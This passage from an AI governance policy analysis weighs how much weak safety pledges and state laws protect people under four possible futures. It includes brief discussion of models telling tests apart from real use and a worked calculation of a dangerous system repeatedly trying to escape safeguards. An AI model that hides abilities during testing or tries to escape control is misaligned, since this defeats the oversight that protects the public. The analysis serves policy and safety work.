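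False reassurance reduces d. If a hospital connects an AI agent to its records because the developer has signed a safety pledge, and the pledge did not make the agent safer, the pledge has increased the risk. There is good evidence that such confidence would be misplaced. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a tested model may still have undetected dangerous abilities. There is much less evidence that anyone has taken more risk because of a pledge, which makes this the least documented of the costs.

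### Four futures

The formula treats B as fixed, but a binding rule is worth nothing if it takes effect after the harm. How much a weak agreement protects people therefore depends on how AI develops. Four futures cover much of the disagreement about that. In the first, AI progresses slowly and the main danger is people misusing it. In the second, developers race towards much more capable systems within a few years. In the third, developers lose control of a system and cannot stop it. In the fourth, a serious but recoverable incident makes politicians willing to act.

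Partial protection is worth much more against misuse than against loss of control. If safeguards block 60 of 100 attempts at fraud, they spare 60 victims. But if a dangerous system makes ten attempts to escape and needs only one success, safeguards that stop each attempt 60 percent of the time will stop all ten only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). A pact that doubled reliability from 30 to 60 percent would therefore still give almost no protection against escape. Safeguards that are 90 percent reliable would stop all ten attempts 35 percent of the time, and 99 percent reliability would raise that to 90 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and a system that learned from its failures would escape more often.

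The table applies this to the four benefits. Cells marked "evidence" are based at least partly on past events, and the others are judgements.

| Benefit | Slow progress with misuse | Fast race | Loss of control | Incident that opens politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct restraint | Some: companies added biological safeguards in 2025 (evidence) | Little: Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its competitors (evidence) | Nothing if safeguards are below the strength needed | Too little to prevent the incident: frameworks did not stop the 2026 break-ins (evidence) |
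| Lasting institutions | Useful: testers find flaws and improve shared methods (evidence) | Fragile: Britain lost early access for 17 days (evidence) | Nothing unless testers detect the danger and someone can stop the system | Useful: officials already have expertise |
| Template for law | Useful: states have time to copy and tighten it (evidence) | Often too late: the first state law took 19 months after Seoul (evidence) | Nothing if the law copies an inadequate standard | Useful, but legislators may copy a weak text in a hurry |
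| Forum after a shock | Little need for one | Some, if governments can meet quickly | Nothing if the harm is irreversible | Some: a declaration followed within four months of the July breach (evidence) |

The weak measures do best in the future described in the first column. Each year of testing adds some protection, and legislators can correct a law that turns out to be too soft. The harm from a low standard is also easiest to repair in this future.

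In a fast race, the same measures mostly arrive late. California's duty to follow a framework took effect 19 months after the Seoul summit, and Illinois's audits will begin more than three and a half years after it. The threshold for covered models could also become outdated. California counts only the calculations used in training, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer. If dangerous models fell below the threshold, only the legislature could extend the law to cover them.

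Every cell in the loss-of-control column contains "nothing" with a condition attached, because a weak agreement could still help if it happened to include the one measure that was needed, such as a working shutdown mechanism. That seems unlikely at present. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for this risk were "vastly underdeveloped" and mostly described research still to be done. Turning such a plan into law would oblige the company to follow it even though it does not yet contain a solution.

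The last column has the most recent evidence, which is mixed. The Paris Declaration came within four months of the July breach of Hugging Face, and many of its signatories already had officials who knew the subject and each other from earlier summits. But the signatories formed a new group, and the existing forum that includes the United States, China and India did not produce a joint response.

An incident can make stronger rules politically possible only if people hear about it. Reporting rules are therefore unusually valuable in that future, even when the rest of a law is weak. New York's 72-hour deadline could alert officials to a near miss while there is still time to prevent a repeat. California's SB 53 defines incidents more narrowly, so a developer whose dangerous model was stolen might have no duty under it to report the theft until somebody was hurt.
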